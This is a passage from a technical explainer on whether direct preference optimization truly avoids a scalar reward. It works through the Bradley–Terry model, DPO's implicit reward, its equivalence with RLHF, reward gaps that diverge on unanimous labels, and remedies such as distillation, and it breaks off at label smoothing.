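# Whether Direct Preference Optimization Really Does Without a Scalar Reward

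## Preferences, rewards and three meanings of "reward-free"

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, with the one a person preferred marked. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the original ChatGPT. RLHF trains a second network to grade answers, then trains the language model to earn good grades. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers adopted it quickly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and the Tülu models among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

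Many writers call DPO "reward-free", but Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Whether the two descriptions conflict depends on what "reward" means, and understanding that requires knowing what RLHF does with a comparison.

### Preference data

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible complete answer, or *response*, y. These probabilities make up the model's *policy*. A preference dataset is a list of triplets (x, y_w, y_l), each containing a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. One widely used dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, holds 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant. Each dialogue ends in two candidate replies and a label showing which one a person preferred.

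Comparisons are popular because people find them easy. Most readers can pick the better of two summaries, even though few could grade summaries consistently from one week to the next. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give this ease as the format's main attraction in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

The label holds little information. The winner may not be correct or even good, since both responses may be wrong and one merely less so. Annotators sometimes give finer judgments that training doesn't use. In Anthropic's early work, they marked their preference on an eight-point scale, and the training step reduced every mark to a win or loss. Much current preference data records no human choice, often because a strong model does the judging. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the winners from a model with 32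 billion parameters and the losers from one with 0.6 billion, so the label in their data records which model wrote the text.

### The two steps of RLHF

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. This starting model serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref.

In the first step the developer trains a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer on top, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. That number is the *scalar reward*, and higher means better. For each triplet the training loss is

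loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the network gives both responses the same reward, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the winner's reward is higher by 1, and rises to 1.31 if it is lower by 1. Training therefore pushes winners' rewards above losers', and the loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards.

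In the second step the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) over the policy's own responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so an unconstrained policy will find responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring responses.

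A small example shows the effect of β. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Keeping the reference policy scores 0.5 whatever β is. Always giving the better response gets a reward of 1 and has a KL divergence of 0.69, so it scores 0.93 with β = 0.1 but only 0.31 with β = 1, which is worse than no training. With β = 1, a policy that gives the better response three times in four scores 0.62.

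### The Bradley–Terry model

The σ in the reward-model loss comes from a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often one response beats the other:

P(y beats y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')).

If the reward gap is 1, then e^(−1) is 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so the better response wins 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap can also be calculated from the win rate. A response that wins 73 times for every 27 losses has odds of 2.7 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 2.7, which is about 1.

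Adding the same constant to all rewards does not change the predicted preferences. Rewards of 103 and 102 have the same gap as 3 and 2, so they give the same 73%. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that the shift does not affect the second step of RLHF either. If every response to a prompt gains 100 points, every policy's average reward on that prompt also rises by 100, so the best policy stays the same. A reward of 5 therefore means nothing on its own, and developers often shift the rewards so that they average zero.

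The model does make a real claim about people, and it shows once there are three responses. Say that A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, and A must beat C 88% of the time. Nothing obliges people to choose that way. If A in fact beats C only 60% of the time, no three numbers will reproduce all three results. (Preferences can also run in a circle, a case that some of the later methods address.)

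Training produces scores anyway. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss above picks the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, measured in KL divergence and weighted by how often the data compare each pair. When the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and the network can express the right scores, the fit recovers the true win rates. When the assumption fails, the fit is a compromise. For true win rates of 73%, 73% and 60%, with all pairs compared equally often, the best scores predict about 61%, 61% and 72%. All three predictions are wrong, and the output doesn't show this.

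Pukdee and colleagues also identify a kind of data that always fits the model. If winners come from one source and losers from another, and the two sources produce responses independently given the prompt, then the model holds with each response's score equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the winning source's probability of producing it and the losing source's. Pairing a large model with a small one, as for Olmo 3, nearly meets these conditions. A reward model would fit such data well, but its scores would measure how closely a response resembles the large model's writing rather than whether people would like it.

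### Which is better, and by how much

A single comparison is *ordinal* information, because it records only which response is better. A Bradley–Terry reward is *cardinal*, since the size of the gap between two rewards matters too. The second step of RLHF needs these sizes because it weighs a gain on one response against a loss on another and against the KL penalty. The comparisons don't include sizes, so training estimates them from how often each response wins.

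Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 choose y. The average loss is 0.61 with a gap of 0.5 in favor of y, 0.58 with a gap of 1, and 0.67 with a gap of 2. Widening the gap lowers the loss on the 73 votes for y and raises it on the other 27, and these effects balance at a gap of about 1. If all 100 people choose y, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, which causes trouble for DPO in particular.

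So a reward gap measures how widely people agree. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly picked person prefers y. But people can agree as widely on a trivial improvement as on an important one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice with sound advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved version in both cases, so the win rates are the same, and so are the Bradley–Terry gaps.

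In practice, datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so they don't show how often one response is preferred to the other. The reward model has to estimate that frequency from similar pairs, and how well that works depends on the network and the data.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer. In their three-prompt example, one model repairs a medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two cosmetic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts. To measure the size of preferences directly, they asked five annotators how much they would pay to swap one response for the other, on more than 25,000 pairs. They then trained one model on these amounts and another with ordinary DPO. When both were compared with amounts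 held back from training, the first model's squared error was 56% smaller. The test favors a model trained on dollar amounts, and the annotators never had to pay, so the result is weak evidence that dollars are the right scale, but decent evidence that Bradley–Terry gaps are on a different scale from dollars.

### What "reward-free" can mean

The disagreement over DPO seems partly verbal. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) divide the field into "reward-based" and "reward-free" methods and call DPO reward-free because it has no explicit reward function, but then explain that it expresses the reward function through the policy. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) uses the same division and defines reward-free methods as those that "eliminate the reward model altogether". *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) goes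 further with the phrase "without relying on explicit scalar rewards", but also discusses ways to improve DPO's "implicit reward". *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) introduces DPO as a "reward-free approach", then begins the derivation by assuming that a hidden reward generates people's preferences. Lambert thinks that readers often misunderstand DPO and that it learns a reward model "at its core".

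These writers are mostly talking about different things. "Reward-free" can be a claim about the equipment, about what training fits, or about the theory behind the method. It is clearer to put three questions to each method:

1. Does the developer train a separate reward model?
2. Does training fit one number per response?
3. Do the method's guarantees assume that people's choices come from such numbers?

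The answers can differ. A system without a separate reward model may still hold a score elsewhere, such as an "implicit" reward computed from the policy's own probabilities. Fitting a number to each response also doesn't require believing that the numbers produce the choices. We can give every team in a football league one points total without assuming that the totals decide the matches. A Bradley–Terry model can even be fitted to data that break the Bradley–Terry assumption, as the 60% example showed, but the fit is then not guaranteed to recover the true win rates.

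Azar and colleagues make a related distinction between two approximations in RLHF. The first replaces preferences between pairs of responses with a reward for each single response. The second assumes that a reward model can reliably score responses unlike those in its training data. A method could drop the reward model, and with it the second approximation, while still treating preferences as if they came from rewards for single responses.

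The claim that a method has no reinforcement learning loop often gets mixed up with these three. In such a loop, the policy repeatedly generates new responses during training, something scores them, and the policy shifts toward the high-scoring ones. Rafailov and colleagues mean the absence of this loop when they call DPO "RL-free". In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe DPO as working without explicit reward modeling and, in the next sentence, as removing the need for iterative reinforcement learning. A reader could easily take these two properties for one.

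Using a reward model and using reinforcement learning are separate choices. Rejection sampling uses a reward model without reinforcement learning: the developer has the model write several responses to each prompt, ranks them with a reward model, and fine-tunes on the best. RRHF, an early alternative to RLHF that Liu and colleagues describe, also avoids reinforcement learning but ranks its candidate responses with a reward model. Xu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can instead run on a ground-truth reward where one is available, with no reward model to train. Developers now do this on a large scale for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The scalar reward is then explicit, but it isn't inferred from preferences.

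The absence of a loop therefore settles none of the three questions. The account of each method below ends with brief answers to them.

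## Direct preference optimization: a reward written as a policy

RLHF fits a reward, then searches for the policy that maximizes it while staying close to the reference policy. In theory, a formula gives the exact best policy for any reward under this objective. DPO uses the formula in reverse to get a reward, up to a constant, from a policy, so a developer can fit the reward by training the policy itself.

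### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The second step of RLHF maximizes

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all responses. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms in the bracket merge into one logarithm:

β Σ π(y) · log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)).

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is the reference probability, scaled up for a high reward and down for a low one. These products don't usually sum to 1, so they aren't yet a policy. Dividing by their total, Z, gives one:

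π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy, with a score of β log Z. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0 and −1, and β = 1.

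| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref · exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.733, so the best policy scores log Z = 0.55. The reference policy scores 0.30. Always answering A scores only 0.31, because the KL penalty cancels most of the extra reward.

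Nobody can fill in this table for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by improving the policy step by step with reinforcement learning.

### Running the formula backwards

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for r gives

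r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

In the table, adding 0.55 to each entry of the last column returns the original rewards. Z is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for every response to a prompt. So it cancels:

r(y) − r(y') = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π*(y')/π_ref(y')).

Z cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt. If annotators compared an answer to a cooking question with an answer to a tax question, two different values of Z would remain.

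Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training, π, in the place of π*. This gives every response an *implicit reward*,

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

and the DPO loss for a triplet is

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

This is the reward-model loss of RLHF with r̂ in place of the reward network's output. Each training step changes the policy and the implicit reward together, because they are two ways of writing the same probabilities.

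For each triplet, the loss uses four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the policy and under a frozen copy of the reference policy. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues print the few lines of code in their appendix. The line after the loss takes each response's log-probability under the policy, subtracts its log-probability under the reference policy, and multiplies the difference by β. The function returns the results under the name "rewards".

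Training doesn't need Z because a language model's probabilities already sum to 1. Suppose people choose among A, B and C according to the rewards in the table. To match their win rates, the implicit reward must fall by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C. That requires A to be 4.53 times as likely as B (0.5/0.3 times e), and B to be 4.08 times as likely as C (0.3/0.2 times e). The only policy with these ratios is the π* in the table.

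The same substitution works for rankings of several responses. The usual model, Plackett–Luce, assumes that a person picks a favorite from the whole set with probability proportional to exp(r), then a favorite from the rest, and so on. The probability of each pick is a ratio with the same factor of Z in the numerator and denominator, so Z cancels again. In the example, the order A, B, C has a probability of 49% under both the original and the implicit rewards.

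### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which it rises fastest, is

−β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)].

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, raising the winner's log-probability and lowering the loser's. The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) scales this update and equals the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the loser is preferred to the winner. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the winner's implicit reward is 2 higher than the loser's and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this factor, the model's text degenerated.

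The factor also determines where training stops when people disagree. With the previous section's vote of 73 to 27, the updates from each side have a combined weight of about 20 at a gap of 1, so they cancel and the gap stays there, as it does for a reward model. If all the votes favor one response, there are no opposing updates and the gap has no finite best value, a problem covered in the next section.

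### Which reward DPO picks

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt makes no difference to either step of RLHF, so Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. For example, rewards of (1, 0, −1) and (101, 100, 99) belong to the same *equivalence class*.

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. The proof takes any reward r and subtracts β log Z(x). This amount depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is in the same class as r. The new reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) by the inverted formula. For the rewards (101, 100, 99), log Z is 100.55, and the subtraction gives 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55 as before.

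Each class contains exactly one such reward. If there were two, they would differ by a constant f, and one policy's probabilities would be exp(f/β) times the other's. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so f must be zero.

DPO therefore loses nothing by writing the reward as a policy. Whatever Bradley–Terry reward a separate network could fit, some policy expresses it. (The theorem allows the policy any probabilities at all. Real networks are more limited, which matters in a later section.)

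The implicit reward also has a fixed zero point, which an ordinary reward model lacks. It is zero when training leaves a response's probability unchanged. In the example, A's reward of 0.45 means that A became 1.57 times as likely, and B's reward is negative because B became less likely. The rewards for a prompt can't all be positive, since one response can only gain probability that others lose. A negative implicit reward therefore doesn't mean a response is bad, since B may be excellent and still lose probability to a better response.

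Rescaling the rewards, unlike shifting them, changes the best policy. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by c. Doubling the example's rewards to (2, 0, −2) keeps the ranking, but the best policy then gives A 92% of the time instead of 78%. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still lead to different policies. The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter in DPO for the same reason, even though DPO trains no separate reward model.

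### When people do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

The derivation assumed that people choose according to a scalar reward. Azar and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that DPO still matches RLHF when this assumption fails. For any win rates, if some reward achieves the lowest possible Bradley–Terry loss on them, then the best policy for the DPO loss is the same as the best policy for RLHF with that reward.

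A reward r and the implicit reward of its best policy give the same gap between any two responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry loss of r equals the DPO loss of that policy. If r has the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, then its best policy has the lowest DPO loss. Otherwise, some policy π' would have a lower DPO loss, and its implicit reward would have a lower Bradley–Terry loss than r, which contradicts the assumption. This proof does not depend on how people made their choices.

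No three scores can reproduce the win rates in the previous section's example (73%, 73% and 60%). The closest Bradley–Terry scores have gaps of about 0.46. With the reference policy from the table and β = 1, RLHF with these scores would lead to a policy of about (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), and so would DPO. DPO therefore has the same error as RLHF's reward model, even though it doesn't use one.

Azar and colleagues require the loss to have a minimum, which excludes rewards that go to infinity. Their result is also weaker if the dataset lacks some comparisons. If people compared only A with B, the loss would determine the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of C. The policy (0.41, 0.09, 0.50) would have the same DPO loss as (0.78, 0.17, 0.04), although C's share differs twelvefold. A separate reward model's score for C would be equally unconstrained. In practice, each network generalizes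 from similar text, but the two won't necessarily generalize in the same way.

A shared optimum also doesn't mean that training reaches it. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a task with a known reward, in which a small model, GPT-2-large, continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO got the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat PPO runs that used the classifier's scores, the true reward, directly. This suggests that PPO failed to reach the shared optimum, rather than that DPO had a better optimum. The task was easy, though, and the classifier's labels contained none of the disagreement found in human data. In a test with a 6-billion-parameter model, people preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to PPO's 58% of the time.

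### Every policy has an implicit reward

The subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" is partly true of any model, whether or not it was trained with DPO. Any policy π that gives every response some probability has a log-ratio, β log(π/π_ref), that can be used as a reward. For this reward, the formula for the best policy multiplies π_ref by π/π_ref, which returns π (with Z = 1), so π is the best policy for its own implicit reward.

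This includes bad policies. One that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has implicit rewards of −1.61, −1.10 and 1.39. It is optimal for a reward that is highest for C, although people like C least. Models fine-tuned only on the winning responses, or on Shakespeare, also have implicit rewards. *From r to Q* (2024) treats each token as a separate decision and reaches a similar conclusion, that a language model's scores for possible next tokens are always optimal for some reward.

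The implicit reward also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gave A, B and C equal probability, the gaps between the implicit rewards of the π* in the table would be 1.51 and 1.41, not 1 and 1. To get a reward from a policy, someone also has to choose π_ref and β.

So we learn almost nothing about a training method from the fact that it has an implicit reward. The stronger claim is that DPO's loss fits that reward to the comparisons. The policy that favors C predicts that A will beat B 37.5% of the time, B will beat C 8% of the time and A will beat C 5% of the time, against true rates of 73%, 73% and 88%. Its average DPO loss is 1.81, compared with 0.69 for the untrained reference policy and 0.51 for π*, the lowest possible. DPO's implicit reward deserves the name because training tests it against the comparisons at every step, whereas fine-tuning on Shakespeare involves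 no such test.

### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the match between the two methods breaks down if the reference policy is poor. Their argument uses the log-odds of a pair, δ = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), where y_w is the response that most people prefer. A positive δ means that the policy gives y_w more probability than y_l. From the formula for the best policy, RLHF's optimum is

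δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β,

where δ_ref is the reference policy's log-odds and Δr is the reward gap. If the reference policy favors y_l strongly enough, δ* is negative, and the best policy still gives y_l more probability. Yang and colleagues hold that DPO's derivation tacitly assumes this never happens. Where it does happen, they say, RLHF stops at δ*, while DPO goes on raising the odds of y_w without limit.

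A numerical example shows RLHF and DPO reaching the same optimum. Suppose the reference policy gives the better of two responses 10% of the time, 73% of people prefer that response, and β = 1. RLHF's optimum multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 9 by about 2.7, which raises the better response to 23%, still less likely than the other. The DPO loss, averaged over all the labels, is also lowest at 23%, where it is 0.58, compared with 0.69 at the original 10% and 0.70 at 50%. Training that made the two responses equally likely would therefore leave the loss slightly worse than no training.

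Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already derived this optimum for both methods in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They show that on Bradley–Terry data, the best policy's odds equal the preference odds raised to the power 1/β, times the reference policy's odds. They also note that this policy can rank the losing response first.

Yang and colleagues' proof is wrong because it counts only the labels on which y_w won. They start from RLHF's optimum, shift a little probability from y_l to y_w, and show that the DPO loss on those labels falls. But in Bradley–Terry data some people choose y_l, and the shift raises the loss on their labels. At the optimum the two changes cancel. The same argument would also work for any reference policy, so if it were sound, the equivalence would fail everywhere, including where Yang and colleagues prove that it holds.

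If every label for a pair favors y_w, DPO's odds grow without limit. But a reward model fitted to the same labels has no finite best reward either, so the contrast is between one-sided labels and a known true reward, not between DPO and RLHF. Elsewhere in their appendix, Yang and colleagues write DPO's optimum as δ_ref + Δr/β. They also grant that RLHF favors y_l in the disputed cases, and defend this as the right trade-off for its objective. DPO makes the same trade-off on Bradley–Terry data that cover all the responses.

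Their objection is still a useful warning that a falling DPO loss shows only that the winner has gained on the loser relative to the reference policy. The loser may still be the more likely response. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues calculate that the loser would remain more likely in 45.5% of pairs at the optimum. The reward term Δr/β averages only 0.20 in their data, while δ_ref has a standard deviation of 47. Even a reward gap of 1 would add only 10. Some of the spread in δ_ref probably reflects length, since each extra token lowers a response's probability. Chen and colleagues note that winners tend to be longer, so a winner can start far behind for reasons unrelated to quality.

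Pairs like these are also hard to reverse in practice. If δ_ref is −47 and β is 0.1, the winner's implicit reward must exceed the loser's by 4.7 before the two responses become equally likely. By then the factor in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.009, and training has nearly stopped on that pair. Chen and colleagues found that DPO seldom reverses the reference policy's rankings. Two models trained with it, Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B, gave the winner more probability in only 42% of test pairs, whereas perfect optimization of DPO's objective would have reached at least 90%.

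Yang and colleagues also deliberately weakened the reference policy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers against a baseline's, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17%, 15% and 16%. Their own method, which requires a larger lead for the winner, reached 28%, 27% and 24%. A poor reference policy evidently hurts DPO, and a larger required lead helps. But the experiment didn't include RLHF runs from the same starting points, so it can't show that RLHF would have done better.

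### DPO and the three questions

1. **Does the developer train a separate reward model?** No. The developer needs only the policy and a frozen copy of the reference policy.
2. **Does training fit one number per response?** Yes. The number is β log(π/π_ref), and DPO fits it with the same loss as a Bradley–Terry reward model.
3. **Do the guarantees assume that people's choices come from such numbers?** The match with RLHF does not, as long as a best-fitting reward exists. The guarantee of recovering people's true win rates does.

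## When one response always wins: reward gaps that grow without limit

The last section set aside pairs on which every label favors the same response. For these pairs, the gap between the two implicit rewards has no finite best value, and endless training would drive the losing response's probability toward zero. Azar and colleagues made this a central part of their case against DPO.

### Why β stops working

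Suppose y beats y' every time, so that the Bradley–Terry reward gap between them is infinite. The best policy multiplies the reference odds of y over y' by exp(gap/β). Dividing an infinite gap by any finite β leaves it infinite, so y' gets zero probability whether β is 0.1 or 1,000.

The penalty weakens gradually as agreement rises. The table shows how often the best policy gives y if the reference policy gives each response half the time.

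| Win rate of y | Reward gap | Share of y, β = 1 | Share of y, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 73% | 52% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 90% | 55% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.99% | 72% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% | 100% |

A developer who sets β to 10 wants a policy close to the reference policy. The setting achieves this in the first few rows of the table but has no effect in the last row, because of the logarithm in the reward gap. Raising a win rate from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the gap, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Azar and colleagues doubt that the second improvement should count as much as the first.

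### A few labels are usually unanimous

People seldom agree completely, but training uses a few labels per pair rather than the true win rate. In Azar and colleagues' example, 80% of people prefer y, so the correct gap is 1.4. If three people label the pair, all three choose y 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the fitted gap is then infinite. Ten labels are still unanimous 11% of the time. Most datasets have only one label per pair, which is always unanimous, and in this example it favors the less popular response one time in five.

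Comparisons with other responses can keep the reward gap between two responses finite, even when one always beats the other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The loss has no minimum if some group of responses wins every comparison against the rest. Raising the group's scores together doesn't affect comparisons within the group, and it keeps improving the fit to comparisons between the group and the rest, however high the scores go. In a typical preference dataset, each prompt has two responses, compared once, so the winner alone is such a group.

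Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses. In their dataset, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. The policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, which a formula turned into probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps at several values of β, with ten random seeds for each. At every β, DPO converged on always answering A, and the results barely differed between seeds.

The experiment confirms that DPO keeps widening the reward gap when one response always wins, but it is a poor guide to how large the gap gets in a real training run. With nine draws per step from three comparisons, the policy was trained on each comparison about 54,000 times, whereas a language model is usually trained on each pair once or a few times. The factor in DPO's gradient also shrinks as the gap grows, to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so under plain gradient descent the gap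 grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Real runs stop at a finite gap that depends on the learning rate, β and the length of training.

### Probability can go to responses nobody compared

The probability taken from the losing response must go to other responses, and a language model can give far more than the two in a pair. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) worked out which responses can receive it, assuming that each response appears in only one pair and that the policy can set every response's probability freely.

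According to their Proposition 1, for any β, every policy that minimizes the DPO loss gives the winner infinitely higher odds against the loser than the reference policy does. Corollary 1 shows that these are exactly the policies in which the total probability of all the losers goes to zero and every winner keeps some probability, however little. The remaining probability can go to responses that no one compared, whose share the loss does not determine, as the last section showed.

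Suppose we have a winner W, a loser L and a response U that no one has compared with anything. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and β = 1.

| Policy | W | L | U | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
| First trained policy | 80% | 0.01% | 19.99% | 0.0001 |
| Second trained policy | 0.8% | 0.0001% | 99.1999% | 0.0001 |

W is 8,000 times as likely as L under both trained policies, so their losses are equal. But the second policy almost always gives the response that the data contain no information about. A larger β only makes training approach such a policy more slowly.

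The corollary shows that this outcome is possible, and a second result gives a case where training leads to it. Fisch and colleagues consider a *bag-of-words* policy, which gives each word a probability and ignores word order. Suppose the winner is "the film is good", the loser is "the film is bad", and the vocabulary contains only these five words. DPO raises the weight of "good" and lowers the weight of "bad", while the updates for the three shared words cancel. As "good" gains probability, the shared words lose it, which makes the winner less likely because it contains all three. When the log-odds between winner and loser reach 6, the winner's probability has fallen from 0.16% to 0.007%, and the probability of "good good good good" has risen from 0.16% to 57%.

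Real language models take account of word order, so they need not behave this way. Still, Fisch and colleagues cite several reports of winners losing probability during actual DPO training. Their analysis suggests the problem is worst for pairs that differ in only a few words.

### Would a separate reward model diverge too?

As the last section noted, a reward model fitted to unanimous labels has no finite best reward either. The theorem that DPO and RLHF share an optimum does not cover this case. A proof about DPO in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also excludes it by assuming that every win rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. One could therefore argue that the problem comes from fitting Bradley–Terry scores to few labels, and that DPO only inherits it.

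Azar and colleagues agree that the optimal rewards are infinite in both cases, but argue that in practice developers regularize their reward models, which makes the models *underfit*. The reward gaps stay smaller than those that would best fit the training labels, so the second step of RLHF works with finite rewards and β has its intended effect. DPO has no reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection.

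For two responses, early stopping protects RLHF and DPO equally at a given reward gap. If a reward model stops at a gap of 3, RLHF's best policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(3/β). If DPO stops when its implicit gap is 3, it has multiplied the odds by the same amount. The answer therefore depends on the further claim that reward models stop at smaller gaps than DPO does. Azar and colleagues support that claim only by citing earlier experience with regularized reward models.

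RLHF and DPO differ more on responses outside the data, such as U. Suppose the reward model scores W at 1.5, L at −1.5 and U at 0. With β = 1 and the reference policy from the table, RLHF has a single best policy, which gives W 86%, L 4% and U 10%. A DPO policy with the same reward gap between W and L could give U 10% or 99% and have the same loss. The reward model's score for U is a guess, but it is finite, and together with the KL penalty it determines U's share.

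### Copying the gaps of a reward model

Fisch and colleagues' remedy brings the reward model back without reinforcement learning. The developer trains a reward model r on the comparisons, then trains the policy to reproduce its gaps:

loss = [(r(y) − r(y')) − (r̂(y) − r̂(y'))]².

If the reward model's gap for a pair is 3, this loss is lowest when the implicit gap is also 3 and rises if the implicit gap is larger or smaller, so the implicit gap has a finite target. Training one model to copy another's outputs in this way is called *distillation*. Fisch and colleagues prove that it leads to RLHF's best policy if the pairs cover every possible response, whether or not the reward follows the Bradley–Terry model. No dataset covers every response, but these pairs don't need human labels, so a developer can generate as many as the budget allows.

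A more cautious version trains the policy to score well under even the least favorable of several reward models. It also penalizes the policy for abandoning responses that the reference policy gives.

To test these methods, Fisch and colleagues trained one reward model to serve as the ground truth for the quality of summaries of Reddit posts, and relabeled a dataset with it. This model tended to give longer summaries higher scores. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. Where the longer summary won half the time or less, every distilled policy scored higher than DPO, and distillation from an ensemble of five reward models generally did best. Where it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding the extra penalty to DPO without a reward model brought no advantage over distillation.

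This is good evidence that a reward model helps when the training data contain a misleading pattern, but weaker evidence about infinite gaps, which the experiment didn't measure. The five reward models came from subsets with deliberately different length biases, so the developer had to know which bias to counter. The judge, the reward models and the policies also started from the same base model, which may favor distillation. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the ensemble method beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons and DPO beat it in 64.2%. When the two were compared directly, the ensemble beat DPO 49.7% to 46.9%. If diverging gaps were badly harming ordinary DPO runs, we would expect a larger difference.

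### Label smoothing

A cheaper remedy assumes that some fraction ε of the labels are wrong. Writing g for the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g).

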